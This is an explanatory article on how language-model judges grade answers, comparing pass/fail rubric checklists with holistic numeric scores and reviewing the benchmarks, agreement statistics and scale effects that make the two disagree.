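# Pass/fail rubrics and numeric scores in assessments written by language models, and why the two disagree

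## Two ways a language model can grade an answer

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess a piece of text and return a verdict, a score or both. The text is usually another model's answer to a user, but it can also be a summary, a translation or a software agent's log. Developers use LLM judges to compare models on benchmarks and to supply the reward when training new ones. Developers mostly use two formats. In one, the judge works through a rubric (a written set of criteria) and marks each criterion pass or fail. In the other, it gives a single number for the quality of the whole answer. The two formats can give conflicting results for the same answer, even when the same model produces both.

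LLM judges became common because the alternatives were crude or expensive. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prosa*, a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, that older automatic metrics count how many words an answer shares with a reference text and correlate only weakly with human judgment on open-ended tasks. Human experts do better but cost far more. In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts took 24 hours in total to mark five models' responses to 50 instructions, at a cost of $1,416. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did the same job in an hour for $19.40 and matched the experts' majority on 89% of the yes/no questions.

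### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

A judge's prompt has a few standard parts. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a study of how to aggregate judge scores, uses five. The first is an instruction that assigns the model the role of evaluator and names the criterion. The next three are the context (the source text, the user's question or the dialogue so far), the candidate answer and, for some tasks, a reference answer. The last specifies the form of the output, in this case one number within a stated range. If the designers have written a rubric, the prompt includes it too.

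The judge returns text, and a program has to extract the mark from it, so designers specify the output closely. Many also have the judge write out its reasoning before giving a mark. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and gives no guidance beyond those three words.

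Besides verdicts and scores, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists pairwise comparison, ranking, multiple-choice selection and written critique as possible outputs. A comparison shows which of two answers is better but not whether either is good enough, so it cannot replace a verdict or a score.

The terms for the two formats come from education, where teachers used rubrics long before anyone applied them to software. Holistic grading gives one overall judgment of a piece of work, while analytic grading marks several aspects of it separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a finer level called atomic, in which each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer. A pass/fail checklist is therefore the most fine-grained form of analytic grading. In coarser analytic grading, which is also common,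 the judge gives each criterion a number, say from 0 to 10.

### A reply about a medicine

In a constructed example of this conflict, a user asks a language model how to take a common painkiller for a week of back pain. The rubric for the reply has ten criteria of equal weight. The reply meets nine of them, which cover points such as the usual single dose, the interval between doses, the risk of combining the medicine with alcohol, and the symptoms that require seeing a doctor. It fails the tenth, which requires the correct maximum daily dose, because the figure it gives is too high.

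The judge passes the answer on nine of the rubric's ten criteria, so the answer's pass share (the fraction of criteria it passes) is 90%. When asked for a holistic score, the same judge gives the answer 3 out of 10.

The two figures differ because they weigh the wrong dose differently, not because of an arithmetic mistake. When criteria have equal weight, the wrong dose can lower the total by at most a tenth, however dangerous the error. A judge giving a holistic score can let the dose outweigh everything else. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, attaches 30 equally weighted pass/fail criteria to each case. Its documentation acknowledges that such a count does not capture how severe an error is and cannot replace a safety audit.

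### Four arrangements in use

In practice, designers combine verdicts and scores in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the judge receives besides the answer | What the judge returns | The medicine reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts added up | A list of criteria | Pass or fail for each criterion | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Holistic score without a rubric | A general instruction | One number | 3 out of 10 |
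| Holistic score with the checklist in view | A list of criteria, as guidance | One number | One number, which the nine passes do not determine |
| Verdict and score together | A list of criteria and a scale | Both | 90% and 3 out of 10, side by side |

InfoBench, published in January 2024, is an early example of adding up verdicts. It consists of 500 instructions, which subject experts broke down into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each with a numbered label, and then a two-sentence summary. It yields eight questions, among them whether every review is just one sentence long. The standard is strict: a single review of two sentences earns a "no". If *m*ᵢ is the number of questions for instruction *i*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer to question *j* is "yes" and 0 otherwise, a model's result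 is the pass share over the whole benchmark:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

DRFR stands for Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-4 the questions one at a time in a single conversation, with its earlier replies still in context. They left the original instruction out of the prompt because they assumed the questions already covered it. A flaw that no question mentions therefore cannot lower the result.

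HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies the same principle to medicine on a much larger scale. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025). Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the result is a weighted sum. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not work against viral infections, and loses 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The judge, GPT-4.1, handles each criterion in a separate request. It returns a short explanation and the value true or false, as the grading prompt in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) shows. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that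 the harmful content is present, so the answer loses points.

A plain holistic score is the simplest to set up because there is no rubric to write. MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of 80 expert-written conversations, made this method popular with a scale from 1 to 10. The score can reflect anything in the answer, including faults that nobody foresaw. But it isn't broken down into parts, so a 3 for the medicine reply doesn't show whether the dose, the tone or something else lowered the score, unless the judge's written reasoning accurately explains it.

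*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, June 2024) gives the judge a checklist but still asks for a single score. It uses 1,024 tasks selected from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. Two language models drafted a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people reviewed the drafts. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, writes down the answer's strengths and weaknesses and then gives a score from 1 to 10. The prompt tells the judge to use the checklist as a guide but not to limit the assessment to it. The output has no field for individual checklist items, so nobody can recompute the score from them.

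The WildBench scale has a short description for every two points. Scores of 5 and 6 are for a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or missing key information, while 3 and 4 are for a poor answer that does not meaningfully help the user. The medicine reply could go in either band. Its factual error suggests a 5 or a 6, but a reader could reasonably think that advice that leads to an overdose is no help at all. Lin and colleagues treat 5 as borderline acceptable. For the final ranking, they subtract 5 from each score and double the result, which turns a 3 into −4.

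This design is easy to confuse with adding up verdicts, since both involve a checklist. Malaquias Junior and colleagues use "rubric scoring" for methods in which the verdicts determine the number, and "holistic scoring" for those in which they don't, whether or not the judge sees a checklist.

The last arrangement, with verdicts and scores in one output, is common in recent benchmarks for technical work. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), which covers 3D scenes written as code, collects scores for several criteria and checks on a list of required items. A program then computes the overall score and the pass verdict. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on compilers, requires each judge response to contain scores, evidence, reasoning and a verdict, but its software recalculates the total from the stored subscores instead of using the total in the response.

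A language model acting as a judge can give an overall verdict that conflicts with its own list of findings. *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, has a rule for this case. If any finding is a fail, the overall verdict becomes a fail; if there are findings and all of them pass, it becomes a pass. According to the benchmark's documentation, the rule makes the output consistent but does not establish that the findings are correct.

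InfoBench, WildBench and HealthBench are outdated as tests of leading models, and so are the models that served as their judges, but their designs are still in use. Malaquias Junior and colleagues use the InfoBench formula, scaled to 100, and reproduce the WildBench score for comparison. Agnoli and colleagues graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews from September 2026 against 41,180 HealthBench criteria and found that the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes the related HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit, alongside benchmarks in which an answer must pass every check to earn any credit.

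### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers test how far a judge can be trusted by comparing its marks with those of people or other judges. The right measure of agreement depends on the kind of mark. A 1 to 10 score is usually ordinal, meaning that the numbers rank the answers but the step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily as large as the step from 8 to 9. Averaging such scores is routine, but it treats the steps as equal.

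The percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree, the obvious measure, can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose that people pass 90% of the criteria across a set of medical replies, and that a judge passes every criterion. The two agree 90% of the time, although the judge has identified none of the failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which the judge in this example gets, means agreement no better than chance.

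The same effect occurs in real data. When Agnoli and colleagues compared an automatic scorer of web pages with human coders, agreement on one criterion was 86% but kappa was only 0.26, because most of the pages met the criterion. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, clinicians labeled 480 medical answers safe or unsafe, and a GPT-4 judge rated the same answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as safe. Agreement was similar, at 88.8%, but kappa was much higher, at 0.73.

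Two further measures suit scores. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, and it runs from −1 to 1. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random noise. A judge that marks every answer exactly two points below a human grader has a perfect tau, because the order is unchanged, but it has a lower intraclass correlation under the versions that require the scores themselves to match, not just their pattern.

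None of these measures shows which of two conflicting results is wrong. Qin and colleagues faced this problem when they examined cases where GPT-4 disagreed with their three experts. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the experts disagreed with one another about the answers of at least two of the five models. Some questions, such as whether a title was "appealing", were worded in a way that left room for disagreement. The researchers set aside the questions on which the experts disagreed, because without a consensus they couldn't treat GPT-4's disagreement as proof of error. Among the rest, they found clear mistakes, such as GPT-4 accepting a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters.

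Two judges can also disagree even when both agree well with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a pipeline for building clinical language models, used the open model Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 as the judge on HealthBench. Scores for the same answering model were 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark and 11.6 points above it on the hard subset. Yet in a separate test, Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another, and Agnoli and colleagues found the same of GPT-4.1. That test covers only criteria shared by many conversations, but Gemma's leniency appeared on criteria written for a single conversation. The test therefore cannot show which judge was more accurate on those criteria.

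In the medicine example, we can check the package leaflet to see whether the judge was right to fail the reply on the maximum dose. How much one dangerous error should count against nine correct statements depends on what the grade is for, so we can't look that up in the leaflet.

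## How a judge decides pass or fail on one criterion

A judge first has to decide what the criterion requires and which words in the reply count toward it, even when the task is only to check a maximum dose against the package leaflet. Two judges can reasonably make these decisions differently.

### The steps of a verdict

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for its judge. The benchmark tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 tasks with 2,593 criteria written by human experts. For each criterion, the judge receives the agent's report and the criterion's text, category and weight. It must interpret the requirement, search the report for relevant passages, assess how completely they meet it, and explain the result.

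The wording of a criterion rarely allows only one interpretation. For example, "States the maximum daily dose" doesn't specify whether a reply can give the dose in tablets instead of milligrams, or whether it must present the figure as a limit. The judge decides such questions by an unwritten standard for what counts as "met".

When the judge searches for evidence, it may count only what is explicitly in the report, and it must quote the passages it relied on and list what is missing. The quotations make a pass easy to check, but checking a fail means rereading the report to make sure the judge didn't overlook anything, and the reports from Google's agent averaged about 7,500 words.

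Finally, the judge labels the criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. It also reports its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, but the scoring formula doesn't use this number, so a pass at 0.55 counts as much as a pass at 0.99.

In this response format, the verdict comes before the reasoning. A language model writes its text in order, so unless it has already reasoned in a separate step, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite order, with reasoning and quotations first and a yes or no last. The judge had to answer no if the information was missing or unclear.

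### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose a different reply to the question about back pain includes the sentence "Take one or two 500 mg tablets, and wait at least six hours before the next dose," but doesn't mention a daily limit. A reader can still work one out, because four doses of two tablets make 4,000 mg in 24 hours. That matches the figure in the leaflet in this constructed example.

A reply may never state the maximum daily dose but still give advice that keeps anyone who follows it within the limit. A judge applying the criterion "states the maximum daily dose" would fail this reply on a conservative reading and pass it on a permissive one.

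Published prompts support both readings. Sharma and colleagues' rules require a judge to disregard what the sentence only implies. But the standard prompt in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, allows a criterion to be met "implicitly through context, tone, or logical implication". The same model could therefore follow both prompts correctly and still fail the sentence under the first and pass it under the second.

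Autorubric also allows the verdict "cannot assess", but the judge should use it rarely, for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text. The sentence about tablets is legible, so the judge has to choose pass or fail.

The toolkit sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request. This keeps the mark for one criterion from influencing the next and avoids the skew toward "yes" that can appear when a judge handles many criteria in one call. But a criterion can lose part of its meaning when the judge reads it without the others. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash, a low-cost Google model, grade college chemistry exams that teaching assistants had already marked against 27 yes/no criteria. In one question, a full explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy earned two points, and a separate criterion gave one point for a partial explanation. On the partial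 criterion, the judge agreed with the assistants about only 5 of 32 answers, which is worse than chance (kappa = −0.39).

The likely cause is the scoring scheme. The maximum score of about 8 adds up only if a student can earn full or partial credit but not both, so the assistants must have left the partial box unticked when an explanation was complete. The judge couldn't know this convention, and a complete explanation does contain a partial one. Marked examples can teach the judge some conventions like this. With five examples per criterion, its accuracy across all four exam questions rose from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong.

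### Two labels or three

A middle label seems the natural home for the sentence about tablets. Sharma and colleagues tested how well judges apply one. Nine experts marked 303 reports, and three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the same reports. The measure of agreement was macro F1, which builds on two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that match the human's. Recall is the share of the human's uses that the judge reproduces. Then

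$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The judge from the kappa example, which passes every criterion although people fail 10%, gets an F1 of 0.95 for "pass" but 0 for "fail", so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two labels and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three, depending on the judge and the agent. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

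Part of this drop comes from the measure itself. A judge that guesses at random among evenly spread labels gets a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The averages over all judges and agents were 0.730 and 0.545. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, that is

$$\frac{0.730 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} = 0.46 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.545 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.32$$

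After the correction, results on the three-label task are still worse, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures. The correction is rough because the real labels were not evenly distributed.

The two results also come from the same verdicts, because the researchers obtained the two-label version by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". Merging can only remove disagreements. If an expert chose "partially satisfied" and the judge chose "not satisfied", they disagree under three labels but agree under two. The comparison therefore can't show what judges would do if they had only two labels. Without a middle option, a judge might well move the sentence about tablets up to a pass.

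Macro F1 also treats every mismatch alike, so confusing "satisfied" with "partially satisfied" counts the same as confusing it with "not satisfied". In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the single yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. Many of the mismatches on those four were near misses, since its label was within one step of the reference in 85% to 93% of cases. The criteria cover different qualities, so the test can't isolate the effect of the number of labels.

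The claim about discriminative power has better support. The three agents finish in the same order with or without half credit for "partially satisfied", and the gap between first and last is 11.1 points with it and 12.8 without. But three agents is a very small sample, and a benchmark average shows little about how fairly a single report is graded. Dropping the half credit lowers each agent's score by 6 to 8 points, which implies, after allowing for penalties, that "partially satisfied" applied to roughly 12% to 16% of the available points. The evidence supports the view that judges apply a middle label less consistently, but it doesn't establish that the label carries no information.

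### Strict and lenient judges

Judges apply different standards even when they have the same prompt and can only choose pass or fail. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three deep research agents on 65 questions about AI research, using 931 criteria. The two judges agreed in 78.5% of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

In most of the roughly 600 disagreements, Gemini passed the criterion and Claude failed it. Gemini's scores for the three agents were 15, 12 and 4 points higher than Claude's, an average of about 10. If we treat these weighted scores as simple pass shares, Gemini passed and Claude failed the criterion in about 16% of the pairs, and the reverse happened in between 5% and 6%, so Gemini was more lenient in roughly three-quarters of the disagreements. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but a consistent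 difference in standards shifts the total.

The judges ranked the agents in the same order, but only Claude's verdicts gave Google's agent a statistically significant lead over OpenAI's. The judges disagreed most on criteria that require critical analysis, where their verdicts differed 28% of the time, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria that require a list or depth. The comparison included no human verdicts, so it doesn't show whether Claude was too strict or Gemini too lenient.

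*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with humans on a benchmark of 30 legal tasks with 457 criteria. Humans passed 47.1% of the criteria, while the LLM judges passed between 55.6% and 62.9%. Even the strictest judge must have chosen pass where the humans chose fail in at least 8 or 9 of every 100 verdicts.

The researchers tried to improve agreement by removing criteria that the judges applied inconsistently. For each criterion, they counted the answers on which all the judges gave the same verdict and calculated

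$$\hat{q} = \frac{n_{\text{agree}} + 1}{n_{\text{total}} + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion with very few answers from getting an extreme value. At the strictest setting, a criterion needed a value of at least 0.80 to stay. A criterion on which the judges were unanimous for 9 of 10 answers has a value of 0.83 and stays, but 8 of 10 gives 0.75, which is too low. On the legal tasks, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human verdict rose from 0.60 to 0.74.

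This procedure needs no human labels, but it can't detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge accepts a vague reference to a statute where a lawyer wouldn't, the criterion counts as reliable and stays in. On the legal tasks, agreement among the judges correlated only weakly with agreement with humans (0.13), and Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't fully remove the mismatch. Part of the improvement in kappa also comes from removing the criteria that are hardest to judge, which makes the test easier.

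### When both verdicts are reasonable

So far, the human verdict has served as the standard, but that is hard to justify for the sentence about tablets, because a thoughtful person could accept either verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, where one person passes the answer and another fails it, because a single person finds both verdicts reasonable.

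The usual way to validate a judge is to ask several people for one label each, take the majority label as correct and count how often the judge matches it. Anyone who finds both labels reasonable still has to pick one. Let $\theta_Y$ be the share of people who accept only "yes", $\theta_B$ the share who accept either label, and $f$ the fraction of this second group who pick "yes" when they have to choose. The share of "yes" answers is then

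$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_Y + f\,\theta_B$$

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot show how many people accept only one answer and how many accept either. Suppose that 40% of people answer "yes" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. It may be that these 40% accept only "yes" and everyone else accepts only "no". Or it may be that 80% accept either answer, with half of them picking "yes", and the other 20% accept only "no". A pass is acceptable to 40% of people in the first case and 80% in the second, but the recorded answers are identical.

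This distorts the validation because judges and people can resolve the same doubt differently. A judge may understand a criterion exactly as people do but look inaccurate because it passes doubtful cases that they fail. Another judge may understand the criterion differently and still match people's labels because it resolves doubt the way they do. The higher pass rates on the legal tasks could come from misreadings, from a different way of resolving doubt or from both, and we can't tell which from the pass rates alone.

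Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual method of selecting judges with one in which people could mark every label they found reasonable, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse when measured by the second method.

Which judge ranks best can depend on an assumption about doubt that the human labels didn't record. In one case study of toxic online comments, the dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who picked "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they set this probability at 20% or lower, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were the closest of five judges to the human ones. At 30%, Mistral Small was ahead, matching 84% of the human decisions compared with Claude's 55%. Researchers therefore have to ask people about their doubt when collecting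 the labels, because they can't reliably correct for it afterwards.

Guerdan and colleagues propose adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In their simulations without rating errors, one rating per item with fully specified options was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item without them. "Maybe" means that the criterion can be read in two ways, whereas "partially satisfied" means that the answer does only part of what the criterion requires. If a rubric offers only the second label, judges may use it for both situations, which could be one reason they apply it inconsistently.

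### Rewriting the criterion

Clearer wording can remove some of the judge's doubt about a criterion. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples in parentheses raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points with two labels. But macro F1 fell by around 20 points when a language model expanded each criterion to about 100 words. The model had been told to add any information that might be missing, so it may well have added requirements that the experts never intended.

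Van der Kuil and colleagues instead used disagreements to find the items that needed rewriting. They worked with a checklist of 21 yes/no items for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. Five language models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that human experts had already marked.

The language models often answered "yes" on too little evidence. One item asked whether a study reported the number of cases per group for each statistical model it tested. The language models tended to answer "yes" after finding the numbers for one or a few, while the human experts answered "no" unless the reporting was complete. The researchers split this item into one about the final model and one about all the models tested. They also added examples to vague items and deleted four items, including one that asked for plots for each model and had an accuracy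 of only about 10%.

On the same studies, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 across the five models and the human marks. Every model also moved closer to those marks:

| Model | Kappa with human marks, original checklist | Kappa, revised checklist | Rank correlation of total scores, original | Rank correlation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
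| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Better wording can't explain the whole increase. The revised checklist left out some of the hardest items, and the researchers converted the old human marks to fit the new items instead of having experts mark the studies again. Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 and 0.61 on two new sets of studies, about educational achievement and adolescent delinquency. This suggests that the revised checklist works beyond the studies that prompted the changes, although there are no results with the original checklist for comparison.

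Some revisions also changed what the checklist measures. Under one original item, a study had to report entropy, a measure of how clearly people fall into the groups, only if its goal was to classify people. The revision removed that condition, which makes the item easier to judge consistently, but a study with a different goal can now lose a point for omitting a figure it didn't need.

Agreement on single items also doesn't guarantee agreement on the total. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely a model's ranking of the studies by number of "yes" answers matches the experts' ranking, with 1 meaning the same order. It rose for four of the models but fell from 0.63 to 0.41 for GPT-5 mini, which agreed best with the experts item by item.

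## How a judge produces a number, and what the choice of scale does to it

A judge that gives a holistic score sums up everything it has read in one number, without first having to decide whether the text meets any single criterion. It produces that number the way it produces any other word, by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of the text.

### From probabilities to a score

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. At the point where the score belongs, the model computes a value called a logit for every token it could write next. If we look only at the tokens that are scores, and $l_k$ is the logit of score $k$, the probability of that score is

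$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of score is. At $T = 0$, the software picks the most likely score (the mode). At higher temperatures, it draws a score at random according to the probabilities, so the same answer can get a 3 in one run and a 6 in the next.

Developers who have access to the probabilities can also skip the draw and compute the probability-weighted mean:

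$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k \, p_k$$

Suppose a judge scores two replies about back pain from 1 to 10. The first is the medicine reply with the wrong maximum dose. The second has the same error and omits the warning about alcohol. The probabilities in this constructed example are as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3 | 4.25 |
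| Second reply | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.45 |

The two replies tie at 3 by the mode, but the first is clearly better by the mean. Its mean of 4.25 describes it poorly, because the probabilities peak at 3 and again at 5, and the mean falls between them. The two peaks would fit a judge with two readings of the reply, one as useless and one as fair apart from a factual error.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode on pairs of answers for which one was known to be better. A judge received one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. Across four judges and several prompt formats, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. In one setup, the judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Using the mean instead of the mode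 there raised accuracy on the 2,985 pairs of the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

Nearly all of this gain comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs. The mode gets half credit for each of these ties, while the mean picked the better answer in 72% of them. This difference accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The mean therefore helps mostly by recovering slight preferences that are lost in a whole-number score.

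When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, for 20% of the pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. GPT-4o evidently used only a few of the 99 numbers.

Writing out reasoning before scoring also changes the probability of each score, because the score then follows from the one argument the judge wrote and not from others it could have written. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. A narrow distribution after a written argument is therefore weak evidence that the judge would give the same score after a different argument. Leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama, and by less than a point for GPT-4o. This doesn't establish that reasoning harms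 scoring in general, since the experiments used only one reasoning prompt per format and included no judges trained to reason at length.

Taking the mean does not always help. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared it with ordinary 1 to 10 scores on ten sets of answer pairs. Average accuracy rose from 74% to 80% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities at the score position were a poor guide to quality. On benchmarks with a reference rating for every answer, the mean hardly changed the correlation with those ratings for Phi-4 and Llama, even though it improved their accuracy on pairs.

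Most developers use the single score that the judge writes, and that score depends partly on chance. Girrbach and colleagues had each of 12 judges score answers to 5,000 prompts ten times at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random draw. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40% to 50% of the time.

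### Thirteen ranges for the same answers

If a score were a measurement of quality, changing the range would be like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The numbers would differ, but a simple conversion would bring them back into line. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this with thirteen ranges. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored 2,284 of its own answers to math, science, coding, chat and instruction-following tasks. The prompt asked for one number between a minimum and a maximum, reflecting correctness, completeness and quality. It gave no description of any score, and only the two limits changed from range to range. The researchers then converted each score to a position between 0 and 100:

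$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S_{\text{raw}} - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 100$$

Across the twelve other ranges, 14.2% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0 to 5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The table gives the share for each range, calculated from the published counts. It also gives the average score on two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (difficult chat requests) and AIME (competition mathematics).

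| Range | Cases more than 10 points from the 0 to 5 score | Average on Arena-Hard | Average on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (reference) | 97.4 | 70.7 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 93.3 | 69.7 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 94.8 | 71.3 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 93.9 | 70.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 93.3 | 71.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 97.6 | 68.9 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% | 98.0 | 68.7 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% | 94.9 | 71.1 |
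| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 94.9 | 67.4 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 94.3 | 68.3 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% | 94.5 | 71.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 88.3 | 67.8 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 89.9 | 65.7 |

A scale of 0.74 to 1.48 is an unlikely choice for a real benchmark, but scores also differ between ordinary scales. The same chat answers average 97.4 on the 0 to 5 scale and 93.3 on the 0 to 10 scale.

The 14.2% disagreement rate includes some ordinary variation between runs. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another study by the same research group, measured this variation by running GPT-5-mini twice with identical prompts at a temperature of 0. The model repeated its own score only 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark. That study used different tasks and prompts, so we can't subtract its figures from the 14.2%. But the 9.6% in the 0 to 10 row is a rough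 ceiling on the variation between runs, because it also includes any effect of the range. This variation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 24.0% for the range from 0.74 to 1.48.

The range mattered more on tasks that left more to the judge's discretion. After adding two benchmarks of open-ended requests and writing, the researchers compared four "judgment-intensive" benchmarks with four on which an answer is right or wrong. On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points in the first group and 11.8% in the second. The groups overlap, since the rate for Arena-Hard in the first group was 9.9%, lower than the 14.6% for AIME in the second. IFEval had the highest rate, 26.0%, and was counted in the first group, although it tests explicit instructions and so seems closer to a checklist than to a matter of taste. Without IFEval, the first group still averages 17.9%.

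Larger and more capable judges were generally steadier. Seventeen judges scored math and science answers on the 0 to 5 scale and again on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The two scores differed by more than 10 points in 5.3% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. There were exceptions, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which was steadier than the version four times its size.

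### Favorite numbers

The most extreme results came from a separate test in which Kim and colleagues varied where the range begins and ends, using the 0 to 100 scale as the reference. With a range from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points. With an equally wide range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did.

The raw scores show what happened. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although the maximum was 7.2. The conversion turns that 7.0 into

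$$\frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} \times 100 = 80$$

so an answer that would have earned 100 on the other scale lost 20 points.

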